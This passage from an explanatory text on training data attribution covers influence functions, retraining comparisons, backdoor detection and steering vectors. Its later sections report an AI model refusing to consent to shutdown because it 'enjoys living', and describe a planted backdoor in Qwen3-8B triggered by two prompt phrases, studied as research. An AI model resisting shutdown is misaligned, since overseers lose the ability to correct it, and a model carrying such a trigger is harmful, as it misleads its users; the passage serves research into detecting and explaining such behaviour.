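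They also tried a small neural network with 2,616 parameters, whose loss does not have a single minimum. Over the 100 most influential images, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86. But they measured each actual change by removing the image and training for another 30,000 steps from the trained network's parameters, rather than retraining from scratch.

Another of their experiments shows why developers liked the method. They trained a model to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital, after deliberately skewing the data so that it included only four children, three of whom had returned. The model misclassified many other children. For one of these errors, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. Looking at the model's parameters did not reveal the problem, because 14 of the 127 features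 had a larger coefficient than the one for being a child.

Koh and Liang warned that the method measures local changes and depends on the model not changing too much. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) later tested it on larger networks in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. For each network, they took the test image with the highest loss and compared the estimates for the 40 most influential training images with the results of retraining. On MNIST, the correlation was 0.95 for a small network and 0.24 for ResNet-50, a much deeper one. The correlation also depended on the test image. For LeNet, an older and fairly small network, it fell from 0.83 to 0.28 when they switched to an image with a typical loss.

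Weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small during training, often helped. Without it, the small network's correlation dropped from 0.95 to 0.41. Most networks did better on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, than on MNIST, but some did even better on CIFAR-10 without weight decay.

The worst results came from ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, where the correlations were below 0.15. Basu and colleagues doubted the retraining there as well as the estimates. When they trained the original model a little longer on all the images, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. A change of that size can easily hide the effect of removing one image in 1.2 million. They still concluded that influence functions in deep learning are fragile in general.

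### Three gaps and two errors

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, asked where the disagreement comes from. They started with retraining from scratch and reached the influence estimate in five changes, made one at a time. They call the differences made by the first three changes "gaps", because each change replaces one question about the example with another, and those made by the last two "errors", because they come from calculating the answer imperfectly.

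The warm-start gap is the difference between the results of retraining from the original random parameters (a cold start) and from the trained ones (a warm start). It would be zero if the loss had a single minimum, but the loss of a large neural network has many, and where training ends depends on where it starts. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, which both start at 0. One example has the loss ½(a − 1)² and the other has the loss ½(b − 1)². Training brings both parameters to 1. If we delete the second example and train from scratch, b stays at 0. If we delete it and continue from the trained model, b stays at 1, because the remaining loss doesn't depend on b. The warm start therefore shows no effect from deleting the second example, even though the cold start shows that the model learned b entirely from it.

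The proximity gap comes from a change made to the formula because a neural network's Hessian often has no usable inverse. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) explains the usual remedy, which is to use a better-behaved approximation to the Hessian and add a small constant λ, called damping, along its diagonal. Damping has the same effect as a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters. In the example of the mean, a penalty with λ = 1 would change the correct answer from 2 to about 3.14, however carefully we calculated it.

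The non-convergence gap arises because developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. Suppose training on 1, 2, 3 and 10 had stopped at θ = 5. Continuing without the 10 would lower θ to 2, a change of 3. Continuing with all four numbers would lower it to 4, so a third of that change comes from longer training rather than from removing the 10. Bae and colleagues regard this part as a nuisance and say influence functions are arguably more useful than retraining to the extent that they leave it out.

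Linearisation error comes from approximating the true path with a straight line. With λ = 1, the damped formula gives 3.25 for the mean instead of 3.14. Solver error arises because inverting the Hessian of a large network would take far too long, so developers use an iterative method and stop it early.

Bae and colleagues measured all five in a range of models. They trained each model on the full dataset, chose 20 training examples at random, and ran every version of the removal for each example. They then measured the distance between the outputs of successive versions. For logistic regression, every distance was zero to three decimal places. The table gives the average distances for a small neural network trained on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and a two-layer language model.

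| Change from the previous version | Name | Clothing network | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start from the trained parameters | Warm-start gap | 2.968 | 57.9 |
| Penalise movement away from them | Proximity gap | 0.385 | 30.8 |
| Replace the labels with the model's own predictions | Non-convergence gap | 0.408 | 61.7 |
| Follow a straight line | Linearisation error | 0.000 | 5.0 |
| Solve approximately | Solver error | 0.007 | 3.3 |

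The gaps were much larger than the errors in both networks. Better mathematics could reduce the errors, but nearly all of the disagreement with retraining would remain.

### The proximal Bregman response function

The version of the removal that includes all three gaps but neither error is what Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. If θˢ stands for the parameters at the end of training and f(θ, x) for the model's prediction on input x, the PBRF is the θ that minimises

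(1/N) Σ Dᵢ(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − (1/N) L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖².

The first term keeps the model's predictions close to what they were. D is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far a new prediction is from an old one. For the squared loss ½(y − t)², D is half the squared difference between the two predictions. This term has the same effect as training the model on its own predictions instead of the original labels. The trained model already fits its own predictions perfectly, so longer training alone does not change it.

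The second term subtracts the real loss on z, which pushes the model to do worse on that example. The third is the damping penalty, which keeps the parameters close to θˢ. Together, the terms describe a model that fits z less well but otherwise changes as little as possible, which is quite different from a model that never saw z.

On MNIST, Bae and colleagues compared the influence estimates of changes in test loss with the changes under three versions of the removal. The correlations were as follows:

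| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small multilayer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

A few extreme cases probably produced the −0.55, so it does not show that the estimates were reliably backwards. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the changes and not their size, was 0.01 for the same network. An appendix to the paper gives −0.10 for what appears to be the same comparison. Correlations from 20 removals are also imprecise. A measured value of 0.22 is compatible with anything from about −0.25 to 0.6, and 0.81 with about 0.57 to 0.92. For most of the networks, the contrast between the last column and the other two is still too large to attribute to chance. For LeNet, the agreement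 with the PBRF is weaker when measured by rank correlation, which is 0.52.

### How much the new target settles

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are not necessarily fragile but "are giving accurate answers to a different question than is normally assumed". For the networks they tested, the calculation does seem accurate, and its disagreement with retraining comes mostly from the choice of target.

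*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* built its new target, the PBRF, to fit the formula, by taking the approximations developers already make and working out which objective would make them correct. A high correlation with the PBRF therefore shows that the last two steps, the straight-line approximation and the solver, introduce little error, but it can't show that the PBRF is something anyone wanted to know.

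The model with parameters a and b illustrates the problem. At b = 1, the slope of the second example's loss is zero, so its influence is zero. The PBRF agrees, since it also leaves b at 1, but a model trained from scratch without the example would have b = 0. This is the saturation problem again, because the example is necessary but the slope is zero. It is most likely to arise when the model has learned an example completely and no other example could replace it.

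Bae and colleagues further supported their view with another experiment. They continued training twice from the same trained parameters, once with the example and once without it, and took the difference. This cancels out the effect of longer training but still removes the example fully. On four datasets, the correlation with influence estimates was between 0.52 and 0.92, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 for ordinary retraining from the trained parameters. So influence functions had done poorly in earlier tests partly because of how researchers tested them.

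The two papers also disagree about whether the starting point for retraining matters. Basu and colleagues got similar results whether they retrained from scratch or from trained parameters. Bae and colleagues found that this choice was one of the largest sources of disagreement between influence estimates and retraining. They suggest that earlier tests used strong regularisation or trained to convergence, which reduces the disagreement but isn't how people usually train networks. This may explain the conflict, but neither paper tests the other's networks under both conditions.

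### Finding bad labels and assigning blame

The change of question does little harm for some purposes, such as finding mislabelled training data. Developers can calculate each example's influence on its own loss and check the examples with the highest scores first. A mislabelled example tends to score highly because the other examples pull the model towards the right label, so the model fits the wrong one only while that example is in the training data.

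Koh and Liang tested this on 4,147 emails, after flipping a tenth of the labels that marked them as spam or not. Checking emails in order of influence found the flipped labels faster than checking them at random or starting with the highest loss. Bae and colleagues ran a similar test with a neural network on MNIST images. Checking 20% of the images in order of PBRF score found over 80% of the bad labels, and influence estimates gave similar results. They compared both methods only with random checking, so their test doesn't show whether, for a neural network, influence functions beat sorting by loss, which takes much less computation.

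Influence scores are still useful for finding mislabeled examples because the task needs only a rough ranking, and a person then checks each example. Whether a label is wrong doesn't depend on any counterfactual about training, and a false alarm takes only a few seconds to dismiss. A rough ranking is also enough for a developer who, as in the hospital case, uses influence scores to pick out examples that may be responsible for a model's behavior and then retrains to check.

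It is much riskier to conclude from a high score that the model would not have behaved this way without the example. That is a claim about necessity, and testing it requires a comparison with a model that never saw the example. In the networks in the table above, influence estimates had little or no reliable relation to the results of that comparison. Nor does a low score prove that an example played no part in the behavior, as the case of b shows.

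Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, warn that mistakes of this kind could lead to unfair compensation for data owners, unwarranted blame, or the removal of harmless data. They trained small language models with and without the sentences that support particular facts, then looked at facts that only the full model had learned. For a model trained on Wikipedia, 19% of the ten most influential sentences per query mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France, and 66% mentioned only one. Sentences that mention only one half may still have helped the model, but few people would name them as the source of the fact.

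Whether deleting data removes a behaviour also depends on what retraining without that data would do. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that recent studies of large language models found that influence estimates only weakly match the effects of actually filtering or reweighting the data. Such studies also raise other questions, such as which behaviour to measure and how to remove examples in groups.

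### One dataset, many possible models

So far we have judged an estimate by how closely it matches the result of retraining, but that result depends partly on chance. The initial parameters and the order of the training examples are random, so two runs on the same data produce different models. A dataset therefore determines a distribution of possible models.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) study this distribution in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. They define an example's distributional influence as the difference between the distribution of some measurement, such as the loss on a test case, over training runs with the example and its distribution over runs without it. Researchers can compare the two distributions by the change in the mean, the change in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the outcomes in one distribution have to move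 to turn it into the other.

The choice of measure affects which example ranks as most influential. In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found one data point whose removal shifted the average prediction the most. Removing a neighbouring point shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. This second point was the most influential by Wasserstein distance, but a developer who looked only at averages would have missed it.

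The change in the mean is an average treatment effect over training runs, so it can be zero even if the example causes a behaviour in some runs and prevents it in others.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". The original model is one draw from the distribution of models trained with the example, and the retrained model is one draw from the distribution of models trained without it, so the difference between them mixes the effect of the example with chance. If removing an example shifts the average loss by a tenth of the standard deviation between runs, a developer would need about 770 runs with the example and 770 without it just to reduce the 95% margin of error to the size of the effect. We should therefore expect a low correlation between influence estimates and single runs on large datasets, even if the estimates are good.

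One retraining run can still be informative if the effect is very large. To judge whether it is, the developer needs to train several times on the full data and see how much the measurement varies. If a behaviour disappears in one run without the example, but is also absent from a third of the runs with it, the disappearance is weak evidence that the example caused the behaviour.

Developers can also repeat the original random choices. When Bae and colleagues retrained from scratch, they reused the initial parameters and, for the original length of training, the order of batches (the small groups of examples used for each update). Repeating these choices comes closest to testing whether the example was necessary for this particular model's behaviour. But removing an example leaves a gap in the sequence, which the developer can leave empty, fill with another example, or close by moving all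 the later examples up. Each option could produce a different model.

The distributional approach also gives influence functions a new justification. Unrolled differentiation, which takes more computation, calculates how each update in an actual training run would change if one example had slightly less weight. Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, its result approaches the influence function as training goes on, apart from movement in directions where the loss is flat. The conditions do not require the loss to have a single minimum. Adding the influence estimate to each of many trained models therefore gives an approximate sample of the models that retraining would produce.

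This is still a first-order approximation. If we train the model with parameters a and b from many random starting points, b always ends at 1 when the second example is included and stays at its starting value when it is left out. The two distributions of b are completely different, but the example's influence is zero at the end of every run.

In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a distribution differently, to avoid the Hessian. They sample many slightly altered versions of one trained model, favoring those that fit the training data well, and record each version's loss on the training example and on the test case. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, giving the example more weight would lower both. The Bayesian influence function is the negative of their covariance, a measure of how strongly they vary together.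 For the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, using θ itself in place of the test loss gives exactly the earlier estimate of 2.5.

Kreer and colleagues tested their method by retraining an image network on many random subsets of CIFAR-10 and checking how well different methods predicted the results. Their method did about as well as EK-FAC, a leading way of approximating the inverse Hessian. It did worse when they fine-tuned a small language model, which they attributed to the difficulty of sampling.

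A penalty on distance, the same device as damping, keeps the samples close to the trained model. They therefore describe the models near that one, not the range of models that fresh training runs would produce. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that there is no rigorous way yet to choose the strength of this penalty or the "temperature", which controls how strongly the sampling favours a good fit. Both settings help define what the method estimates, so two teams that choose different values are estimating different quantities.

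## Finding the training data behind a language model's behaviour

Suppose a company fine-tunes a language model by training it further on a few thousand examples of one task. The model answers science questions well, but it picks a wrong answer whenever the prompt contains two specific phrases. Someone may have planted training examples that taught it to do this, and an auditor wants to find them.

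Many tools score training examples for their influence on a behaviour, but they often rank the same examples very differently. Researchers have usually attributed this to poor approximations, but Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that, more fundamentally, the tools estimate different quantities, so their rankings could differ even if every calculation were exact.

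### Three choices behind an influence score

A claim about influence has a definite meaning only after someone has made three choices:

- The behaviour is the number we read off the model, such as the probability of one answer or the loss over a whole response.
- The change to the data might be to remove the example or to give it more weight.
- The training process is how we imagine the model responding to that change. It might train again from scratch, settle into a nearby minimum, or take one more training step.

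The influence of an example is then the expected value of B(θ′) − B(θ), where B is the behaviour, θ are the real model's parameters, and θ′ are the parameters that the imagined training would produce after the change.

The choice of behaviour to measure can change how training examples rank by influence. Suppose a model choosing between several answers gives each one a score called a logit, then converts the logits into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between them. Removing example P lowers every logit by 2, so the probabilities stay the same. Removing example Q lowers only answer A's logit, by 1, which makes A less likely. P therefore has more influence than Q on A's logit, but only Q influences the loss, which depends on A's probability.

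The imagined training process can matter just as much. In the earlier model with parameters a and b, deleting the second example had a large effect if training started from scratch but none if it continued from the trained model.

Li and colleagues tested each choice separately on FashionMNIST, using a simple classifier whose loss has a single minimum so they could calculate the effects accurately. For each of 1,000 test images, they ranked 1,000 training images by influence. They then changed one of the three choices and compared the new ranking with the old one using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The last column converts τ into the share of pairs of images that both rankings put in the same order, which is 50% by chance.

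| Choice that differs | Rankings compared | τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss and lead over the best rival answer | 0.747 | 87% |
| Behaviour | Loss and logit | 0.408 | 70% |
| Change to the data | Removal and a tiny extra weight | 0.980 | 99% |
| Change to the data | Removal and an extra weight 10,000 times larger | 0.771 | 89% |
| Training process | One training step and five steps | 0.957 | 98% |
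| Training process | One training step and settling into a nearby minimum | 0.043 | 52% |

The last row compares two common ways of estimating influence. Methods that compare gradients estimate the effect of a single training step, while influence functions estimate the effect of the model settling into a new minimum. Their rankings were almost unrelated, even for this very simple classifier. The methods estimate different quantities, so an auditor can't conclude from this disagreement that either one is broken.

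### A backdoor in a science quiz

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger. Li and colleagues planted one in Qwen3-8B, an open language model with eight billion parameters, while fine-tuning it on questions from a science quiz. Each prompt began with either "Review Set" or "Practice Set", and some prompts ended with a note that a "calibration protocol" was active. They trained the model to give a wrong answer only when the note appeared in a "Review Set" prompt.

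The training data had 5,000 examples. The 500 poisoned examples contained both phrases and a wrong answer. Another 500 had the note in a "Practice Set" prompt and kept the right answer. The other 4,000 were clean. After fine-tuning, the model gave the planted wrong answer to 80.9% of test questions with both phrases. It was still about 94% accurate on questions with only one of the phrases.

TracIn was the most successful method for finding the poisoned examples. It uses copies of the model saved during training. For each copy, it calculates to a first approximation how a training step on a given example would change the measured behaviour. The example's TracIn score is the sum of these local sensitivities along the path that training took.

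The table below shows how well TracIn did with four measures of behaviour. Average precision is high when the poisoned examples are near the top of the ranking, and a random order scores about 0.1. For the last column, Li and colleagues removed the 500 top-ranked examples, a tenth of the data, and retrained the model.

| Behaviour measured | Average precision | Poisoned share of the top 500 | Attack success after retraining |
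|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of the wrong answer | 0.872 | 84% | 5.3% |
| Its lead over the best rival answer | 0.782 | 75% | 5.1% |
| Loss over the whole response | 0.481 | 50% | 56.3% |
| Loss over the explanation only | 0.104 | 11% | 79.5% |
| None (random order) | 0.105 | 11% | 80.9% |

The differences come from the structure of the poisoned examples. Each response gives a correct explanation followed by a wrong answer. One explains that a mug is not a living thing and then chooses the mug as the living thing. Loss over the whole response averages the one wrong word with dozens of others, and loss over the explanation excludes it.

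The best measure depends on the fault. In another experiment, Li and colleagues kept the right answers but replaced their explanations with ones from other questions. A simpler method, which compares gradients only in the final model, then had an average precision of 0.596 when it used loss over the explanation and 0.242 when it used the answer's lead over the alternatives.

The imagined training process also affected the results. On the backdoor, the simpler method scored only 0.221 even when it measured the logit of the wrong answer. A likely reason is that the model already fits most of the poisoned examples by the end of training, so their gradients are small.

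These results depend on the auditor already knowing what triggers the wrong answers and which answer to measure. When Li and colleagues used the logit of the wrong answer but left the calibration note out of the test prompts, TracIn's average precision fell from 0.872 to 0.308. When they kept the note but used the logit of the right answer, it fell to 0.061. An auditor who had noticed occasional wrong answers but not the phrases that trigger them would find far fewer of the poisoned examples.

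The method also worked less well on some models. With the logit of the wrong answer, it scored 0.855 on Google's Gemma 2 but 0.464 on Meta's Llama 3.1, where the backdoor worked only 49% of the time.

### What the removal test shows

Removing the top 500 examples and retraining tests whether those examples, as a set, were necessary for the attack. Without them, the attack would mostly have failed. Removing 500 random examples made no difference, so the smaller amount of data can't explain the result. The remaining 5% attack success is probably ordinary error, because removing all 500 poisoned examples also left it at 5%.

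The test doesn't show that any one example was necessary, and other results suggest that none was. The simpler method's top 500 included about 110 poisoned examples, and after they were removed the attack still succeeded 79.5% of the time. Those 110 added almost nothing given the other 390 or so, which were enough for the attack when combined with the rest of the data. The 80 or so poisoned examples left after the TracIn removal were not enough.

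The test also doesn't show that every example in the set was a cause. TracIn's top 500 included about 80 clean examples, and removing 500 clean examples in a separate run had no effect. These 80 are like the sneeze when "dropping a match and sneezing" starts a fire. The auditor can say that the set contains what caused the backdoor, but would need further tests before blaming whoever supplied a particular example.

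Chance also affects these results. One method's top 500 included only about 57 poisoned examples, yet removing them cut the average attack success to 62%, with wide variation between the three training runs. Removing a similar number with other methods had almost no effect. A single retraining run could therefore have made a poor selection look good.

### Groups of similar examples

The effect of removing a group can be very different from the sum of the effects of removing each member alone. The numbers 1, 2, 3, 10 and 10 have a mean of 5.2. Removing one 10 lowers the mean to 4, a change of 1.2, because the other 10 still keeps the mean high. Removing both lowers it to 2, a change of 3.2 rather than 2.4. Influence functions are even less accurate here, since they estimate a change of 0.96 for each 10, or 1.92 for the pair.

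The gap can be much larger when a model learns a fact from several documents. Suppose ten documents state the same fact and the model would learn it from any one of them, which is called overdetermination. Removing any single document changes nothing, so testing each one separately would make all ten seem irrelevant, even though the model would not learn the fact if all ten were removed.

If we add documents instead, each one is enough to teach the fact on its own, so the ten separate gains add up to ten times the gain from adding all ten together. Summing the single scores of redundant documents therefore underestimates the effect of removing the group and overestimates the effect of adding it.

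### Repetition and distractors

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how repetition affects the search for training data. They built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, in which a language model learns invented facts from documents written for the purpose. The model can't have learned these facts anywhere else, so the researchers know which documents they came from.

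In one task, the facts are about made-up functions that always return the same value. In the other, they are rules for sorting objects, such as that a suitcase with a red strap goes to the "Birch" queue and any other suitcase goes to "Cedar". Each fact has from 1 to 50 documents. If a fact has N documents, the score is the share of them that a method ranks in its top N.

TRAK is a widely used method based on compressed gradients. With 50 functions, its score fell from 0.88 when each function had one document to 0.07 when each had fifty. The score of EK-FAC, the version of influence functions mentioned earlier, fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Yu and colleagues also added distractors, which are single lines that copy the wording of the test question and give the same answer but are about a different function. The distractors reduced TRAK's score to about zero and EK-FAC's average from 0.59 to 0.06.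 Simple word matching still scored 0.96, because each function has a unique name.

The decline may have occurred both because each document had more duplicates and because the model saw it less often. To keep the length of training the same, the researchers showed the model each document 200 times when there was one per function and only 4 times when there were fifty.

Yu and colleagues trace much of the failure to how methods score a document. Most methods average over all its tokens (words or pieces of words), although only a few state the fact. The usual training loss makes this worse. If the model gives the correct token a probability of p, the gradient of the loss contains the factor 1 − p. At p = 0.99, that factor is 0.01, so saturation occurs at the level of individual tokens, and those the model has learned best add little to the score.

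They replaced the loss with the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)), whose gradient does not contain this factor, and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with fifty documents per function and distractors, a basic gradient method scored 0.01 with neither change, 0.30 with only the top ten tokens, 0.35 with only the new loss, and 1.00 with both. The sorting rules remained difficult, and EK-FAC averaged only 0.55 on them even with both changes.

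The benchmark rewards a method for finding the documents that state a fact, even if the model didn't need those documents to know it. With only one document per function, the model still answered 89% of questions correctly, so a single document was nearly sufficient if the model saw it often enough. With fifty, probably no single document was necessary. For the sorting rules, however, the model was right only 55% of the time with one document per rule, little better than a coin toss, and 96% of the time with fifty.

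A further experiment on an older benchmark distinguishes the training examples that state a fact from those a model needs to learn it. Yu and colleagues chose 50 facts that a small language model had learned from 1.56 million training examples, of which 11,522 stated one of the facts. When they retrained the model without any of those 11,522 examples, accuracy on the 50 facts fell by only 9 percentage points, from 86% in models retrained on the full data. When they instead removed the same number of examples chosen by EK-FAC with both changes, accuracy fell by 46 points. That set included only 28% of the examples that stated one of the facts.

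So the examples that stated these facts were mostly unnecessary, even as a group, and many of the examples that mattered more did not state them. Removing the EK-FAC set also lowered accuracy by 14 points on other facts of the same kinds, which suggests that some of the removed examples had taught the model what kind of answer a question calls for. An auditor looking for the source of a fact, perhaps to credit its author, would want the documents that state it, but making the model forget the fact would also require finding the influential examples that don't state it.

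### Scoring a set as a whole

*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) deals with redundancy by scoring whole sets of examples. It measures a prediction's uncertainty by its entropy, which is larger when more outcomes are plausible. One score, information loss, is how much the uncertainty rises when we withhold only that set from the training data. The other, information gain, is how much the uncertainty falls when we train on the set alone. Information loss, like necessity, is about removal, while information gain is closer to sufficiency.

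A small example shows how these scores treat duplicates. Suppose we are estimating a quantity whose variance is 1 before we see any data, using two measurements that each have a noise variance of 1. After n measurements, the variance is 1/(1 + n). For a normal distribution, the change in entropy is half the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two variances.

| Score | One measurement | Sum of the two single scores | Both as a set |
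|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Information loss | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.55 |

As with the ten documents, the sum is too high for information gain and too low for information loss. Scoring the pair as a set gives the right answer to both questions. The two answers are the same here only because the pair is all the data.

A trained neural network gives one fixed prediction with no uncertainty. Tailor and colleagues therefore replace it with a statistical model built from the network's gradients, in which examples with similar gradients carry similar information. Checking every possible set of examples would take far too long, so they start with the most informative example and repeatedly add whichever one adds the most information to those already chosen. A near-duplicate of an earlier choice adds little, so it ranks low.

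One test was to find small sets of images that would be enough to train a classifier. Training on 500 images from CIFAR-10, 1% of the training set, gave 35.3% accuracy when the images were chosen by information gain and 30.8% when they were chosen at random. Choosing by ordinary influence scores gave 23.2%, partly because those scores selected too many images from some classes. Choosing by information loss did much worse than choosing by information gain, so the examples whose removal most damages a prediction are evidently not the best ones to train on alone.

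They also planted a backdoor in an image classifier, with 50 poisoned images behind each wrong answer. Information loss ranked essentially all 50 at the top, while EK-FAC found about 6% of them. A simple comparison of the network's internal representations found 98.5% without scoring sets. The result is useful for finding poisoned images, but it doesn't show that scoring sets is why information loss did better than EK-FAC.

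Another drawback for the auditor is that the statistical model's uncertainty depends on the inputs and not on their labels, and the score has no sign. A high score means that a set carries a lot of information about the language model's output on a prompt, but it doesn't show whether the set pushed the language model towards the wrong answer or away from it.

### Influence functions and the shutdown request

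Retraining is practical for a model fine-tuned on 5,000 examples, but it is extremely expensive for a large model trained on much of the internet. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues at Anthropic and the University of Toronto used influence functions to study such models without retraining them. Their largest model had 52 billion parameters, compared with 300 million in earlier work.

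In the best-known example, a user asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down. The assistant refuses, saying that it enjoys living and learning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential text found was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer called Hal pleads with its crew to stay. Another influential text was about a man struggling to survive in a desert. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top texts merely shared words with the conversation, such as "continue" and "existing".

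Grosse and colleagues concluded that larger models generalise more abstractly, and that the assistant was probably imitating characters and descriptions in its training data. Their evidence is about local sensitivity, so it does not show that science fiction was necessary for the assistant's refusal to be shut down, or that a model trained without such stories would have agreed.

They checked their estimates on small networks and the 810-million-parameter model, comparing them with the proximal Bregman response function, which keeps the model close to its trained state, rather than with the results of retraining. They stated that they had not examined how well this function captures what happens in training. The calculations also used models that had not been fine-tuned, all smaller than the assistant that gave the response. The results therefore show at most how the response became available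 to a model before fine-tuning, not why the finished assistant gave it.

A score of 1 means adding one more copy of a text would multiply the probability of the whole response by about 2.7. Grosse and colleagues plotted the scores for eight prompts. No text scored above 1, and few scored above 0.1, which corresponds to a rise in probability of about 10%. They inferred that the model had learned these responses from many texts together.

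That seems plausible, but small scores for individual texts can't show what would happen without a whole group of them. The stories about AI might be necessary as a group, or other writing about survival might have been enough without them. To find out, someone would have to train a model without those stories.

The same difficulty makes it harder to tell whether the assistant was imitating a character or planning to survive. Grosse and colleagues found no influential texts about complex plans, which they took as weak evidence against planning. But they acknowledged that if the model had learned to plan from many examples, the influence might be spread too thinly for any single text to stand out.

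## Steering vectors: adding a direction and removing it

One way to find out why a large model refuses to be shut down would be to retrain it without the science fiction in its training data. A much cheaper way is to change the finished model's internal computation while it writes its response. For every token, each layer of the model produces a list of numbers called an activation. In Llama 3.1 8B the list has 4,096 numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Many researchers believe that concepts such as formality or honesty correspond to directions in this space.

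Researchers can add a direction to the activation and see whether a behaviour appears, which is closer to a test of sufficiency. They can also remove the part of the activation that lies along the direction and see whether a behaviour goes away, which is closer to a test of necessity. Producing a behaviour by adding a direction doesn't by itself show that the model normally uses that direction, though people often take it as proof.

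### How to add and remove a direction

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations during a run to change its behaviour. To extract one for formality, they write pairs of prompts that differ mainly in how formal they are, and record the activation h at one layer, usually at the last token. With n pairs of a formal prompt x⁺ and an informal prompt x⁻, the steering vector is the average difference:

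v = (1/n) Σ [h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)].

Whatever the two prompts in a pair have in common cancels out. Any consistent difference besides formality also stays in v, so if the formal prompts tend to be longer, v will partly be a direction for length.

To steer the model, researchers choose a strength α and replace the activation with

h′ = h + αv.

A negative strength pushes the other way. Directional ablation removes a direction instead. If d is the direction scaled to length 1 and μ is the average activation, the formula is

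h′ = h − [(h − μ) · d] d.

The part in square brackets is how far h is from the average along d. Subtracting it sets the coordinate along d to its average value and leaves everything perpendicular to d unchanged. If h = (5, 2), μ = (1, 1) and d = (1, 0), ablation gives (1, 2). Some researchers set the coordinate to zero instead, which is a different counterfactual and would give (0, 2).

Subtracting a steering vector differs from removing a direction d by ablation. Steering adds the same vector to every activation, whereas ablation doesn't change an activation whose component along d is already average.

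### A behaviour with two triggers

Suppose an activation has two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and a behaviour appears when max(h₁, h₂) is above 2. From (0, 0), adding 3 along the first direction gives (3, 0), which triggers the behaviour. From (3, 3), setting h₁ to zero gives (0, 3), and the behaviour remains because h₂ is still above 2. The behaviour at (3, 3) is overdetermined because either number is enough to trigger it, just as either script was enough to wipe all the records.

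Suppose that h₁ is always 0 on real prompts, so only h₂ ever triggers the behaviour. Steering along the first direction still triggers the behaviour, although the model never uses that direction. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction. The model may also use a direction even when steering along it fails. If the behaviour needs both h₁ and h₂ to be above 2, adding 3 to h₁ from (0, 0) has no effect, but removing h₁ from (3, 3) stops the behaviour.

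Strong steering can also push activations outside their normal range. If h₁ stays below 4 on every real prompt, adding 30 puts the model in a state that its training never covered, and its response may reveal little about how it normally works. Activation patching, which copies in an activation from another run, reduces this risk.

### Steering a model into Chinese

In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) tried both adding and removing a direction for the language a model replies in. Earlier research had shown that a simple classifier can identify the language from a model's activations, but information can be present in an activation without affecting the output.

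Srivastav tested seven models from four families, with roughly 1 to 27 billion parameters. To find the direction at each layer, Srivastav recorded activations for thousands of sentence pairs with the same meaning in two languages. Principal component analysis gave the directions along which these activations varied most, and Srivastav chose the one that best separated the two languages. A steering strength of 1 moves an activation by the average gap between the two languages. As a control, Srivastav added random vectors of the same length.

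The table shows the share of Chinese characters in the output of Qwen 3.5-2B, a small model with 24 layers. Both steering results used strong settings, and the English-prompt result used layer 18 and a strength of 5.

| Intervention | English prompts | Chinese prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | almost 0 | 0.890 |
| Add the language direction | 0.994 | 0.001 |
| Add a random vector of the same length | 0.027 | 0.866 |
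| Remove the direction, early and middle layers | – | close to 0.890 |
| Remove the direction, last layer | – | 0.176 |

Adding the language direction switched the language almost completely, while adding random vectors of the same length hardly changed it. The vector's length therefore can't explain the switch.

Ablating the direction at the last layer eliminated most of the Chinese, which agrees with the steering result that the direction affects the output language. But ablating it at early and middle layers changed almost nothing, even though steering from Chinese to English worked across a broad range of layers. The model may have other ways to represent the language, like h₂ in the toy example, or later layers may recover the language from the rest of the prompt.

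The two interventions also differ in size. The average μ lies halfway between the two languages, so ablation moves a typical Chinese activation by half the gap, while steering at strength 2 moves it by twice the gap. This difference could explain some of the disagreement between the tests.

Srivastav compared steering with random vectors but did not run the same comparison for ablation. The missing control matters because English seems to be the default for these models, and some of the larger Qwen models drifted substantially towards English even under random vectors. Ablating a random direction at the last layer would help show whether the drop to 0.176 was specific to the language direction. Srivastav interprets the drop as a fallback to English, not as proof that the direction is strictly necessary.

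A strength of 5 pushes a typical English activation far past the average Chinese one. Weaker steering sometimes worked too. At layer 20, a strength of 1 switched Qwen completely from Spanish to Chinese with little repetition. But in all 20 combinations of model and steering direction that Srivastav tested at every layer, strong steering in the later layers eventually made the output repetitive or otherwise broken.

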